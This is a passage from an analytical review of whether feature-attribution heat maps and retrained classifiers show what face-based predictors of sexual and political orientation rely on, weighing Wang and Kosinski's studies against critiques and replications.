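Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, removed most of this doubt by ensuring that only an added artefact could predict the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and added an artefact to every picture with a positive label. The artefacts were blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise and a watermark. Because the labels were random, a network that did well on new pictures had to be using the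 artefact. About 70 of their 100 networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy.

The methods should have placed nearly all the attribution in the area where the artefact could appear, but none of the five did so consistently. SHAP did best, placing 69 per cent there on average. A random map would have placed 40 per cent there, because the area covered 40 per cent of the picture. SHAP's results depended strongly on the artefact, and its attributions rose most steadily with the network's accuracy when the artefact was a watermark. The methods also tended to do better when a watermark was present than when its absence was the reason for a negative prediction.

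An attribution map that highlights the right region is not reliable evidence that a classifier ignores a shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on unrelated backgrounds and added a shortcut, which was either a coloured patch, a telltale background or a colour cast over the whole image. They trained networks with a penalty for attributions that did not match the clothing. On average, the penalty raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but it raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures that showed only the clothing raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, though it helped less with the colour cast, which also covers the clothing.

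### Which methods give weight to a suppressor?

The opposite error is to credit a suppressor, a feature that by itself carries no information about the label. In their two-feature model, Wilming and colleagues found this error in gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one example, and counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would reverse a prediction. They also found it in pixel flipping, which removes a feature and measures how much worse the classifier does. Researchers use pixel flipping to grade other methods too, so a map can score better for highlighting a suppressor.

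M-plots, which show the average score for examples with the same feature value, assigned no importance to the suppressor. Like activation patterns, they measure dependence on a feature, not sensitivity to it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that methods that assign importance to suppressors can't settle questions about confounding.

### A theorem about what attributions can reveal

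Benchmarks test existing methods, so a better method might still succeed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on a whole family of methods. They consider a user who has the attributions for one example and wants to know how the score would respond to a moderate change in one feature, for instance whether it would stay level or rise.

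The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. In a complete method, the attributions add up to the difference between the example's score and the average score on a baseline. In a linear method, if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

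The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bends outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size normally meet the second condition.

Let p be the lowest chance, over all level models, that the user's rule correctly calls the score level. Let q be the lowest chance, over all rising models, that it correctly calls the score rising. The theorem states that

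p + q ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves a total of 1, so no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee anything better.

To see why, suppose a score depends only on brightness, measured from 0 to 1, and that the photograph has a brightness of 0.6 and the baseline is black. Because there is only one feature, completeness makes its attribution equal to the score at 0.6 minus the score at 0. One model's score rises from 0 to 1 as brightness goes from 0 to 0.4, then stays level. Its attribution is 1, although a small change in the photograph's brightness has no effect. Another model's score falls from 0 to −1 as brightness goes from 0 to 0.4, then climbs steeply, passing 0 at 0.6. Its attribution is 0, although raising the brightness to 0.7 adds 0.5 to the score. In both cases, the attribution measures the difference in score between black and the photograph, but the user asked only about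 the effect of small changes to the photograph.

The theorem concerns the worst case, which training might rarely produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets. On the three image datasets, all five methods did little better than guessing. On tabular data, simple methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better. The image result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the experiments treated each pixel as a feature, while people read heat maps by region. However, the theorem also extends to groups of features.

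*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The features' order of importance can differ between equally accurate models, so a ranking that is correct for one model may be wrong for another.

The theorem leaves some uses of attribution open. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change, and all the methods recover the behaviour of a linear model. The Stanford readout is linear in the embedding, but its score is not linear in the pixels. The theorem does not directly cover Wang and Kosinski's masking maps, because the effects of hiding one square at a time need not add up to the total that completeness requires.

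The user can also change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the score never changes by more than the feature does, and the user wants to detect a change of at least 0.01 in the score when the feature moves by up to 0.05. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random trials would have a 92 per cent chance of detecting it. For ten features at once, they estimate that about 20,000 trials are enough for a chance above 90 per cent.

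### The case for heat maps

Heat maps have exposed real shortcuts. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation on a network that classified pictures of horses and cars, and found that it highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), grouping similar maps let researchers find such shortcuts without suspecting them beforehand. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that the map might have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not learned to use it. But the map did lead the investigators to the shortcut, which they could then check in other ways.

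In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a network had learned to associate a white square in the corner of a picture with the label "automobile". On pictures with the square, the brightest point of the attribution map fell inside it 96 per cent of the time for a gradient map and 100 per cent for Grad-CAM. On pictures without the square, the brightest point still fell in that corner 92 per cent of the time for Grad-CAM and 56 per cent for the gradient map. Since these pictures had no square, the network's training is a likelier explanation for Grad-CAM's result than the square's visibility.

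Attribution methods also found compact cues in other recent tests. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in varying shares of the training images, and its method placed more of the strongest pixels on the patch as the patch became more common. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measured how much the image and the text each contributed to predictions by classifiers that use both. Its method compared the balance in each prediction with the model's usual balance, and flagged every case driven by a planted image cue, with no false alarms.

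Defenders can also reply that many failures come from using a method on an unsuitable task, since a map of locations can't be expected to isolate a cue that has no particular location. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) attributes its own negative result to the task, because the signs that a picture was artificial were spread through its texture. It notes that several methods beat chance at locating objects. This defence is fair, but it doesn't help someone who has only a heat map and doesn't know whether the cue is compact or diffuse.

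Zhou and colleagues recommend first training models that must use a known cue and checking that the chosen attribution method finds it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* similarly calls for simulations that resemble the real application. For the Stanford classifier, an investigator could give face photographs random labels, brighten those with one label, fit a new readout to their VGG-Face embeddings and repeat the masking experiment. If the resulting map looked like the published ones, those maps could not rule out that the original classifier used lighting.

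### Which face cues would a heat map find?

Glasses are the closest match to the cues that heat maps have revealed. Like a hospital tag, they are compact and have sharp edges, and cropping puts them in roughly the same place in every picture. A map would probably highlight glasses if the classifier used them, but it might also highlight them if the classifier ignored them. Comparing the map with one from a readout known to ignore glasses would help tell these cases apart.

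Makeup falls in between. Lipstick and eye makeup cover small areas, so an attribution map could well mark the right place, but it couldn't separate the makeup from the shape beneath it. Foundation changes the colour of the whole face, so it is more like the colour cast or the shifted hue.

None of the planted cues is a good match for expression, because a smile moves parts of the face that are already there rather than adding something new. Its effects are concentrated around the mouth and eyes, so an attribution map may highlight the right area. But that wouldn't show that the classifier used the smile, since it could also use the shape of the mouth. Zhou and colleagues could treat attribution to an area as attribution to the artefact only because their random labels made everything else in that area useless to the classifier.

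Lighting clearly belongs with the cues that heat maps missed. It affects the whole picture, and most of the maps in Clark and colleagues' experiment followed the picture's brightness whether or not the network had learned to use it. Soft focus is much like the blur that Adebayo and colleagues planted. None of these benchmarks planted a change of pose, but turning the head or raising the camera shifts every part of the face and leaves no separate mark to highlight. A heat map would therefore probably miss pose too, or show it only as highlights on the outline and features of the face.

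## Do lighting, glasses and camera angle explain the results on dating-site photographs?

Heat maps are poorly suited to detecting lighting and pose, so researchers have also tested dating-site photographs more directly. They remove most of the information from each photograph and check whether a newly fitted classifier can still predict the label. Wang and Kosinski kept only the geometry of the face, and their classifier could still predict it, which is their best evidence that facial structure plays a role. Later researchers kept only blurred colours or only the edge of the picture, and their classifiers could also predict the label.

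### A classifier that received only landmarks

Face++, an online service for analysing faces, marks 83 points, or landmarks, on a photograph: 19 along the outline of the face, 20 on the eyes, 18 on the mouth, 16 on the eyebrows and 10 on the nose. As Leuner describes the method, Wang and Kosinski measured the distances between the points within each part of the face and divided them by the distance between the eyes to correct for the size of the face in the picture. They then compressed the results and fitted a logistic regression. The regression received no colours, so eyeshadow or a tan could affect it only by causing Face++ to misplace a point.

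With five photographs per person, this classifier reached an AUC of .85 for men and .70 for women, compared with .91 and .83 for the readout of VGG-Face embeddings. The outline of the face alone gave .75 and .63. Wang and Kosinski argued that grooming was unlikely to explain these results, since people can't easily change the outline of their faces. The results are stronger evidence than their argument from VGG-Face's training, because the classifier's input was restricted and so they don't depend on what a network is supposed to discard.

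But landmarks are positions in a photograph, so they depend on more than the shape of the head. A smile moves the corners of the mouth, and a beard can hide the jaw. Calling Bullshit, the website of a course on misleading uses of data, lists weight, diet, grooming and choice of photograph among possible reasons for the differences in facial outline. It also objects that Wang and Kosinski never directly tested whether the two groups' face shapes differed, although they found that a measure of facial femininity correlated with the classifier's scores.

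### How much can a camera angle change?

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell made the most specific objection to Wang and Kosinski's landmark result in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They suggest that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger and the nose and forehead smaller, while straight women tend to hold the camera higher and gay men and lesbians tend to hold it level. As evidence, they point to the nostrils in Wang and Kosinski's composite faces. Nostrils show more from below, and they are darker in the composite of straight men than in that of gay men. Among the women's composites, they are darker in that of lesbians.

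A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the tip of a nose is 5 cm below the bridge and 2 cm in front of it. To a distant camera raised by an angle θ, the nose appears to have a length of

5 cos θ + 2 sin θ

This is 5.3 cm from 10 degrees above and 4.6 cm from 10 degrees below, a difference of about 15 per cent. Wang and Kosinski removed faces tilted up or down by more than 10 degrees, so both photographs could have stayed in their sample. Dividing by the distance between the eyes doesn't correct the error, because raising the camera doesn't change that distance.

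Camera angle could therefore produce the kind of differences the landmark classifier found. It could also affect the classifier that used VGG-Face embeddings. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that Tom White's classifier used VGG-Face's output to pick out the faces turned to the right among 576 test images without an error. But they inferred the difference in camera angle from the composites and did not measure it in individual photographs.

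### Glasses, makeup and tans

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also surveyed 8,000 Americans, asking 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance, habits and sexual orientation. Straight women wore eyeshadow more often than lesbians. Gay men and lesbians were more likely to wear glasses, and to like how they looked in them. Men attracted only to women were 35 per cent more likely than men attracted to men to have a beard, goatee or moustache. Among men under 31, they were 75 per cent more likely. The difference in facial hair disappeared for men in their forties, which fits fashion better than a lasting effect of hormones before birth.

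Given a lesbian and a straight woman, a program that used eyeshadow alone to tell them apart was right 63 per cent of the time. It guessed that the woman who wore eyeshadow was straight, and chose at random if both or neither did. A linear classifier using the answers to seven questions, on eyeshadow, other makeup, lipstick, long hair, short hair, glasses and outdoor work, was right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy on such pairs is equivalent to an AUC, so this is close to the .71 that Wang and Kosinski reported for a single photograph of a woman.

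The similarity shows that presentation could carry enough information to produce such a score, but not that the photographs contained it. People may take their glasses off for a picture, and a photograph doesn't directly show whether someone works outdoors. The survey also gives no comparable figure for men, for whom the Stanford classifier did better.

The researchers also disagreed about why the composite of straight men was darker than that of gay men. Wang and Kosinski suggested that testosterone might contribute by darkening the skin. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues pointed to sunlight, because straight men in their survey more often reported a tan and were 29 per cent more likely to work outdoors. Both explanations assume that the skin itself was darker. In a footnote, Wang and Kosinski reported a correlation of .19 between the brightness of men's photographs and the predicted probability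 of being gay. This correlation is weak, with less than 4 per cent of variance shared, but average brightness is only one aspect of lighting.

In their note to critics, Wang and Kosinski dispute the suspicion that dating photographs are especially revealing. They say that the classifier did about equally well on Facebook pictures, and that human judges did no better with the dating photographs than other judges had done with standardised ones. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reply that people also choose their own Facebook pictures. They cite an earlier study in which people identified gay men with about 58 per cent accuracy from pictures the men had chosen themselves, but only 52 per cent from pictures posted by friends.

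Studies of human judges had already prompted a similar dispute. Cox, Devine, Bischmann and Hyde found that the pictures they used of gay men and lesbians were of higher quality than those of straight people, and questioned earlier research on that ground. Rule, Johnson and Freeman (2016), in *Evidence for the Absence of Stimulus Quality Differences in Tests*, disputed that other studies had the same problem.

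### Leuner's replication

Leuner repeated the main experiments for a master's thesis with 20,910 photographs of people from many countries. With one photograph per person, the readout of VGG-Face embeddings reached an AUC of .68 for men and .77 for women, and the landmark classifier reached .62 and .72, so both beat chance on new data. The eyes were the most predictive part of the face and the outline was among the least predictive, whereas in the Stanford study the outline had predicted the label at least as well as any other part.

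Leuner then reduced each photograph to a grid of 5 by 5 pixels and fitted a logistic regression to the 75 colour values, without using VGG-Face. The AUC was .63 for men and .72 for women, about the same as for the landmarks. When each photograph was reduced to a single pixel, the AUC with one photograph per person was barely above chance. The useful information was therefore mainly in how the colours varied across the picture, rather than in its average colour.

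A picture blurred to 25 coloured squares can still show roughly how much of the picture a face fills, where the hair begins and whether the chin is dark. Leuner's description of the blurred pictures as containing no information about the shape or size of facial features is therefore too strong. The result doesn't exclude a small contribution from structure, but it shows that a classifier doesn't need fine detail of the nose or jaw.

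The way Leuner collected the photographs is a more serious problem. All the straight people came from one dating site, while over 90 per cent of the gay people's pictures that Leuner downloaded came from two others, one for gay men and one for gay women. A classifier could therefore have learned to distinguish the sites. Leuner acknowledges that different sites may compress images differently. The sites may also have attracted people from different countries or ethnic groups, which would affect both the facial landmarks and the colours in a blurred face.

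Leuner suggests that another reason for the high scores for women is that some of those labelled straight were transgender. Leuner split the photographs at random into fitting and test data and doesn't mention keeping each person's pictures together. If the same woman appeared in both, a readout of recognition embeddings could have predicted her label from her identity.

### Balancing beards and glasses

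To test whether facial hair explained the result for men, Leuner selected photographs so that exactly half the men in each group had it. The AUC was about .67, compared with .68 before. Leuner correctly concludes that facial hair alone isn't responsible for the prediction, but the original classifier may still have used it.

In the full sample, 57 per cent of straight men and 44 per cent of gay men had facial hair. The AUC of a yes-or-no cue is .5 plus half the difference between the two proportions, so facial hair alone gives about .565. If the classifier made full use of facial hair and the rest of its information was unrelated to it, removing the difference would lower the AUC from .68 to roughly .67. Leuner found such a drop, but the experiment was too imprecise to distinguish this classifier from one that ignored facial hair.

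Balancing the groups for glasses was even less informative for men, because 20 per cent of both gay and straight men already wore them. Among women, 20 per cent of gay women and 4 per cent of straight women wore glasses, but Leuner had too few pictures of straight women in glasses to run the test. Classifying these women by glasses alone would give an AUC of .58.

### Measured head angles and restyled portraits

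Leuner also tested the camera-angle explanation, using Face++'s estimates of how far each head was turned or tilted. Upward or downward tilt, which is the angle that matters for the chin and forehead, had a correlation with sexual orientation of .10 for women and .03 for men. For two groups of equal size with bell-shaped distributions, a correlation r corresponds to a separation of

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

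The resulting AUC is .56 for women and .52 for men, well below the landmark classifier's .72 and .62. The camera angle that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues proposed therefore seems too weak to account for Leuner's landmark results, especially for men. Tilting the head towards one shoulder had a stronger correlation for men, at .16 (an AUC of .59), but this only rotates the face within the picture and leaves the distances between landmarks unchanged.

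These figures support the Stanford side, with some reservations. Leuner had already removed the photographs taken at the steepest angles, and errors in Face++'s estimates would weaken the correlations. Leuner also didn't measure the distance between the camera and the face, which changes the face's apparent shape. The differences in angle that Leuner found were mostly in the predicted direction, since straight women favoured high angles more than gay women did, and gay men favoured them slightly more than straight men did.

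In another experiment, Leuner kept the classifiers fixed and changed the photographs. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell had each posed for two portraits that differed in camera angle and glasses, and in facial hair for the men and makeup for the woman. For each person, each of Leuner's three classifiers gave the two portraits the same label. If every label were a coin toss, the chance of this would be 1 in 512.

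However, a coin toss is a poor comparison, because even a classifier that relied partly on glasses would often give two pictures of one person the same label. A man whose probability fell from .95 to .55 when he put on glasses would keep his label despite the large change. Leuner reports only labels, not probabilities. The portraits also shared their lighting, background and colour of clothing. Consistent labels are not good evidence that a classifier relies on structure, since the blurred-image classifier was just as consistent as the others with almost no facial detail.

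### Borders, blurs and brightness

Dawei Wang's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Where Do We Come From?*, avoided several of these problems. (Yilun Wang, a different researcher, wrote the Stanford study with Kosinski.) The photographs all came from one American dating site and showed 5,124 men and 10,340 women whom software had classified as white. Dawei Wang matched the gay and straight groups on age and number of photographs, and kept each person's pictures together when dividing the data for fitting and testing.

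When Dawei Wang averaged the Stanford method's predictions over each person's photographs, the AUC was .662 for men and .702 for women. The result for women is close to the original single-image figure of .71, but the result for men is well below the original .81.

Dawei Wang then used Face++ to score twelve attributes of each photograph: six expressions, three head angles, smiling, whether the eyes were open, and glasses. A regression on these scores alone reached .609 for women and .551 for men. The result for women is well below the full classifier's, though Dawei Wang calls it almost comparable. Measured by squared separation (d²), which adds up across unrelated cues, the twelve attributes achieve about 27 per cent of the full classifier's separation for women and 9 per cent for men. They don't include makeup, hairstyle, beards or lighting, which could add to these shares.

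The differences in presentation also varied between samples. In Dawei Wang's photographs, gay men smiled less than straight men and wore glasses more often. Leuner found no difference in glasses between gay and straight men, and the composite of gay men had the more pronounced smile. A smile might therefore count as evidence for the label "straight" in a readout fitted to Wang's sample and for "gay" in one fitted to Leuner's.

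To test the background, Dawei Wang covered the centre of every photograph with a rectangle and enlarged the rectangle in 29 steps. After each step, Wang ran the masked pictures through VGG-Face and refitted the compression and regression. With half of each picture hidden, the AUC was .602 for men and .620 for women. With only 3.3 per cent visible, a border less than two pixels wide, the AUC was still .568 for men and .540 for women, both reliably above chance.

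The dissertation reports large effect sizes for the border, but these come from comparing the classifier with a random one. By the usual conversion from AUC, the border separates the groups by 0.24 standard deviations for men and 0.14 for women, which is small. In a tightly cropped picture, the border may also include hair, a cap, the neck or clothing as well as background.

Blurring gave similar results. Dawei Wang blurred each photograph by shrinking it to fewer pixels and enlarging it again, then refitted the classifier. With one pixel, which held only the photograph's average red, green and blue values, the AUC was .563 for men and .529 for women. With 5 by 5 pixels, the AUC from a single photograph was .564 for men and .565 for women. The figure for women was far below Leuner's .72. Dawei Wang passed the blurred pictures through VGG-Face and Leuner did not, which may explain part of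 the gap, but differences between Leuner's dating sites are another likely reason.

The table compares these results. Dawei Wang's figures average the predictions over all of a person's photographs.

| Information available to the classifier | Photographs per person | AUC, men | AUC, women | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, whole face | 5 | .85 | .70 | Wang and Kosinski |
| Landmarks, outline only | 5 | .75 | .63 | Wang and Kosinski |
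| Whole photograph | 1 | .68 | .77 | Leuner |
| Landmarks, whole face | 1 | .62 | .72 | Leuner |
| 5 by 5 pixels | 1 | .63 | .72 | Leuner |
| Whole photograph | All | .662 | .702 | Dawei Wang |
| Twelve attributes | All | .551 | .609 | Dawei Wang |
| Border, 3.3% of the picture | All | .568 | .540 | Dawei Wang |
| Average colour | All | .563 | .529 | Dawei Wang |

Dawei Wang also measured the brightness of the face and the background separately. Both were brighter in gay men's photographs than in straight men's, and darker in lesbians' photographs than in straight women's. On a scale from 0 to 1, face brightness averaged .443 for gay men and .426 for straight men, and background brightness averaged .415 and .397. At least part of the difference in apparent skin tone probably comes from how people light, edit or choose their photographs, since neither testosterone nor a tan would brighten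 the background.

Lighting may not fully explain the colour values. The backgrounds of gay men's pictures were 4 to 5 per cent brighter in each of red, green and blue, as one would expect from stronger light. Their faces were 5 per cent brighter in red, 4 per cent in green and under 3 per cent in blue. This uneven pattern could partly reflect a small difference in skin colour, makeup or the way cameras process faces.

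### How secure are the original figures?

Wang and Kosinski list Leuner's and Dawei Wang's studies as successful replications of their own study. That is fair for predicting the label, but neither study reproduced their AUC of .81 for a single photograph of a man.

Independent data are especially useful here because the files that Wang and Kosinski shared are disputed. The statistician Andrew Gelman published an anonymous reanalysis of them in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*. The reanalysts shuffled the data five million times and applied the published selection procedure after each shuffle. They always obtained at least 3,994 gay men and 3,760 lesbians, more than the 3,947 and 3,441 that Wang and Kosinski reported. When they shuffled a later version of the data and refitted the classifier, every AUC was below .57.

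Gelman did not check the analysis, and doubted the reanalysts' view that only one explanation was possible. Wang and Kosinski had added a little noise to the shared data to protect people's privacy, but say this had minimal effect on the results. The order of the rows should have little effect on a regression, so such a large fall suggests an error in either the shared files or the reanalysis. Leuner and Dawei Wang collected their own photographs, so their results don't depend on these files.

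### A cue can be sufficient without being used

In the journal version, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), Dawei Wang concludes that the algorithm used the differences in presentation to classify people. The experiments don't establish this for the classifier that received whole photographs. Wang fitted a new regression for every mask and every degree of blur, using only the information that remained. The results show that a cue is sufficient to predict the label better than chance, but they don't show that a classifier with access to the whole face would use it.

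Even if a readout can detect a thin border from VGG-Face's embedding when the picture contains nothing else, it may not detect the same border around a face, because the face may affect the embedding much more strongly. Leuner's blurred-image classifier is further removed from the original because it bypassed VGG-Face altogether.

Even if the embedding of the whole photograph retains the cue, the regression may give it no weight, as happened with smiling in the earlier example, where jaw width fully accounted for it. Brightness might similarly add nothing to a classifier that already had access to expression, hairstyle and facial shape.

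Language researchers have tested this inference directly. In natural language inference (NLI), a model predicts whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A model trained on the hypothesis alone still beats chance because of accidental patterns in the data, such as words that are common in one class. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger edited the context of examples that such a model had labelled correctly, so that the right answer changed. Models trained on the full input could still use the context to override the misleading pattern. They therefore did not rely on the hypothesis alone, even though it was enough to beat chance.

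A later study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that full models sometimes do rely on such patterns, depending on the task and the data. So a partial model's success doesn't show whether the full model relies on them.

A model's failure on part of the input can also be misleading. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), researchers put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, so that only the pair revealed the label. A model that saw both sentences could use the pattern to predict the label perfectly, but models that saw only one could not detect it. A face classifier could similarly compare the brightness of the face with that of the background, even if neither predicted the label by itself. An AUC of .5 from the border alone would therefore not have proved that the background was useless.

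The same reasoning applies to the landmark classifier. Its success suggests that facial geometry, as it appears in photographs, is sufficient to predict the label, but it doesn't show that the classifier trained on VGG-Face embeddings used geometry. Wang and Kosinski's conclusion about faces requires only that facial structure be sufficient, so this is less of a problem for them than for their critics. The problem for them is that landmarks can also reflect expression, weight and camera position.

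The retrained classifiers give a rough idea of how much a cue could contribute by itself. In Dawei Wang's sample, a classifier retrained on average colour alone achieves about 14 per cent of the full classifier's squared separation for men and 2 per cent for women. Even if the full classifier used all of that information, most of its performance would have to come from other cues, which could be structure but also expression, makeup, hair or the pattern of light across the face. Average colour could contribute more in combination with other cues, for instance by correcting the classifier's measurement of another feature.

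### Did the classifier ignore the background?

Wang and Kosinski inferred from their masking heat maps that the classifier focused on the face and ignored the background. Dawei Wang's border experiment tested new classifiers on a different set of photographs, so it doesn't contradict the maps, but it removes one reason for accepting the inference, the assumption that a closely cropped background contains little information. The edge of the picture probably contained usable information, especially for men, and a map averaged over many small masks could easily miss a contribution that weak.

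The brightness measurements are a greater problem for this use of the maps. The face and the background were brighter or darker together, so the classifier could have picked up the scene's lighting from the face alone, like the face-only classifier in the two-pixel example.

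## Do predictions survive when the photographs are standardised?

People on dating sites pose, groom themselves and choose their pictures, so researchers who study those photographs have to separate facial structure from nuisance cues afterwards. A photographer can instead hold the cues fixed when taking the pictures. Suppose a readout's score is w₁s + w₂n, where s and n are again its readings of structure and of a cue such as a smile. If n is the same in every photograph, w₂n adds the same amount to every score and doesn't affect how people are ranked, however large w₂ is. Any remaining accuracy must come from something that still varies between the photographs.

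Predicting a label from standardised photographs tests whether facial structure is sufficient, but it doesn't show what a readout fitted to everyday photographs uses. The loss of accuracy after standardising doesn't measure how much nuisance cues contributed, because smiles and turned heads in everyday photographs also add noise that can hide a difference in structure.

The cue also has to be constant, not just weak, because a regression can compensate for a weak cue with a large weight. Smiles a tenth of their usual size could in principle separate the groups as well as before, as long as they still affect the embedding.

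### Political orientation in everyday photographs

Kosinski has applied this approach to political orientation, which he first studied in ordinary profile pictures. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) used Facebook and dating-site pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. VGGFace2, a successor to VGG-Face, turned each picture into 2,048 numbers. A LASSO logistic regression then used these numbers to predict whether the person was liberal or conservative. The AUC was .72 for American dating-site users and .73 for Facebook users. When Kosinski compared only people of the same age, gender and ethnicity, the AUCs fell to .68 and .71.

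Kosinski also measured how well some nuisance cues alone predicted the label. Among Facebook users, head pose gave an AUC of .58 and expression .57, while facial hair and glasses gave only .51 to .52. Together they reached .59, which corresponds to about 14 per cent of the full classifier's squared separation (d²).

Measurement error explains little of this gap. Face++ estimated pose and expression, and its estimates had an average correlation of .72 with the ratings of two research assistants. If the assistants were exactly right and the software's errors were random, removing those errors would raise the .59 only to about .62. But the list of cues left out makeup, hairstyle, lighting and image quality. Kosinski accepts that a broader set of better-measured transient features could fully account for the predictions. In an interview for PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence can predict political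 beliefs from expressionless faces*, he said much of the signal in profile pictures probably comes from choices such as expression and head orientation.

### 591 faces in a laboratory

In *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) removed most of those choices. They used photographs of 591 people taken at a private American university in 2018 and 2019. The participants wore black T-shirts, took off their jewellery and shaved off any facial hair. They cleaned their faces until a fresh wipe showed no trace of cosmetics, and pulled back their hair. They sat upright against a neutral background, with the camera at eye level, then breathed out slowly, relaxed their faces and closed their mouths. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis chose the best picture of each person and cropped it from the hairline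 to the chin.

Each participant answered five questions about politics, which gave a score from conservative to liberal. Women were more liberal on average, so a readout could have gained accuracy just by recognising gender. The researchers therefore removed the part of the score that age, gender and ethnicity could predict. They then fitted a linear regression with a LASSO penalty to the VGGFace2 embeddings to predict what was left, each time leaving out the person whose score they were predicting.

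The predictions correlated at .22 with the corrected scores (95 per cent confidence interval .15 to .30). Age, gender and ethnicity alone gave a correlation of .23 with the original scores, and adding the face-based predictions raised it to .31. A correlation of .22 explains slightly less than 5 per cent of the variation in political views. Kosinski and colleagues compare it to how well job interviews predict success at work, and acknowledge that it can't determine what any one person believes. Still, it suggests that such predictions don't come entirely from beards, makeup and obvious differences in pose.

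### The same readout on politicians

The researchers next took a readout fitted only to the white participants and applied it to profile pictures of 3,401 American, British and Canadian politicians. Its predictions correlated at .13 with party affiliation, grouped into liberal and conservative. The correlation was .14 for smiling politicians and .10 for unsmiling ones. It was .08 in Britain and .15 in both the United States and Canada.

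The laboratory photographs contained no beards or open smiles, so the readout couldn't have learned that these predict political views, but it could still respond to them. A longer chin and a raised head may shift an embedding in similar directions, so a readout that learned to use chin length might also give a higher score to someone who lifts their head. If conservative politicians lifted their heads more often, the readout would classify them correctly for the wrong reason. The separate results for smiling and unsmiling faces make it unlikely that a simple difference in smiling explains the predictions, but they don't address head angle.

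Politicians are also an unusual test group because, as Kosinski and colleagues point out, differences between their faces may reflect what liberal and conservative voters like in a candidate. The correlation of .13 therefore shows that the readout detects something in faces outside one group of students, but it is weaker evidence of a link between a person's face and their own beliefs.

### How much accuracy did standardising cost?

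The laboratory correlation was .21 before the correction for age, gender and ethnicity. Kosinski and colleagues compare this with a correlation of .38, which they derived from the AUC of .72 for everyday photographs. They suggest that the laboratory study's smaller sample and more tightly controlled photographs could explain the difference. But the two correlations aren't directly comparable, because the everyday sample left out centrists and people who didn't know their political orientation. Telling liberals from conservatives is easier than placing everyone on a scale that includes moderates.

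It is fairer to convert the laboratory result into an AUC for groups like those on the dating site, where 27 per cent of users called themselves conservative and 23 per cent liberal. Suppose these groups were the outer quarters of a bell-shaped distribution of views. If predictions have a correlation of r with views across the whole distribution, the average predictions for the two quarters differ by about 2.54r standard deviations. After a small adjustment for the spread within each quarter, r = .22 corresponds to an AUC of about .66, with a confidence interval of .61 to .71. This interval includes the .68 for American dating-site users of the same age, gender and ethnicity.

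| Photographs | Information used | AUC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, US | Whole face | .73 | Kosinski |
| Facebook, US | Head pose, expression, glasses and facial hair | .59 | Kosinski |
| Dating site, US | Whole face | .72 | Kosinski |
| Dating site, US, same age, gender and ethnicity | Whole face | .68 | Kosinski |
| Laboratory, corrected for age, gender and ethnicity | Whole face | About .66, converted from r = .22 | Kosinski and colleagues |
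| Politicians | Whole face | About .57, converted from r = .13 | Kosinski and colleagues |

The conversion is rough because the laboratory sample leaned strongly liberal and people who answer "don't know" on a dating site aren't necessarily moderates. If the labelled groups were the outer thirds instead of the outer quarters, the laboratory figure would be .64. Even so, these numbers give little reason to think that standardising the photographs destroyed most of the signal, especially since the laboratory readout was trained on only 590 people and the dating-site classifier on hundreds of thousands.

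The two readouts may use different features even if their accuracy is similar, since the one fitted to everyday photographs could also use hairstyle and head pose.

### The weaker result for human raters

The abstract of the 2024 study reports almost the same accuracy for human raters (.21) as for the algorithm (.22), but the human figure is much less reliable. Kosinski and colleagues recruited raters online, showed each one five faces and averaged the ratings for each face. A single rating had a correlation of .02 with the corrected political scores. The correlation rose to .10 with eight raters per face and peaked at .21 with eleven, then fell to .16 with twelve and .02 with thirteen.

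Few faces had that many ratings. The .21 comes from 145 faces, with a confidence interval from .05 to .36, and the result for thirteen raters comes from 59 faces. The researchers rightly attribute the later fall to the shrinking number of faces, but the instability of small samples could also have produced the peak.

Averaging doesn't easily explain the peak either. If raters make independent errors, averaging n of their ratings multiplies a weak correlation by about √n, so eleven raters would raise .02 to about .07. The .02 is uncertain and could be as high as .10, so the raters may have had some ability. But they don't provide a second measurement as strong as the algorithm's.

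### What the laboratory controls leave open

Kosinski and colleagues checked whether participants still showed slight expressions after being told to relax. They scored six emotions with Face++, and a regression on all six predicted political views no better than chance (r = .00). An obvious difference in expression between people with different political views is therefore unlikely. However, software that recognises open smiles and frowns may miss a slight tension at the corners of the mouth, and the researchers accept that neutral faces can contain traces of emotion.

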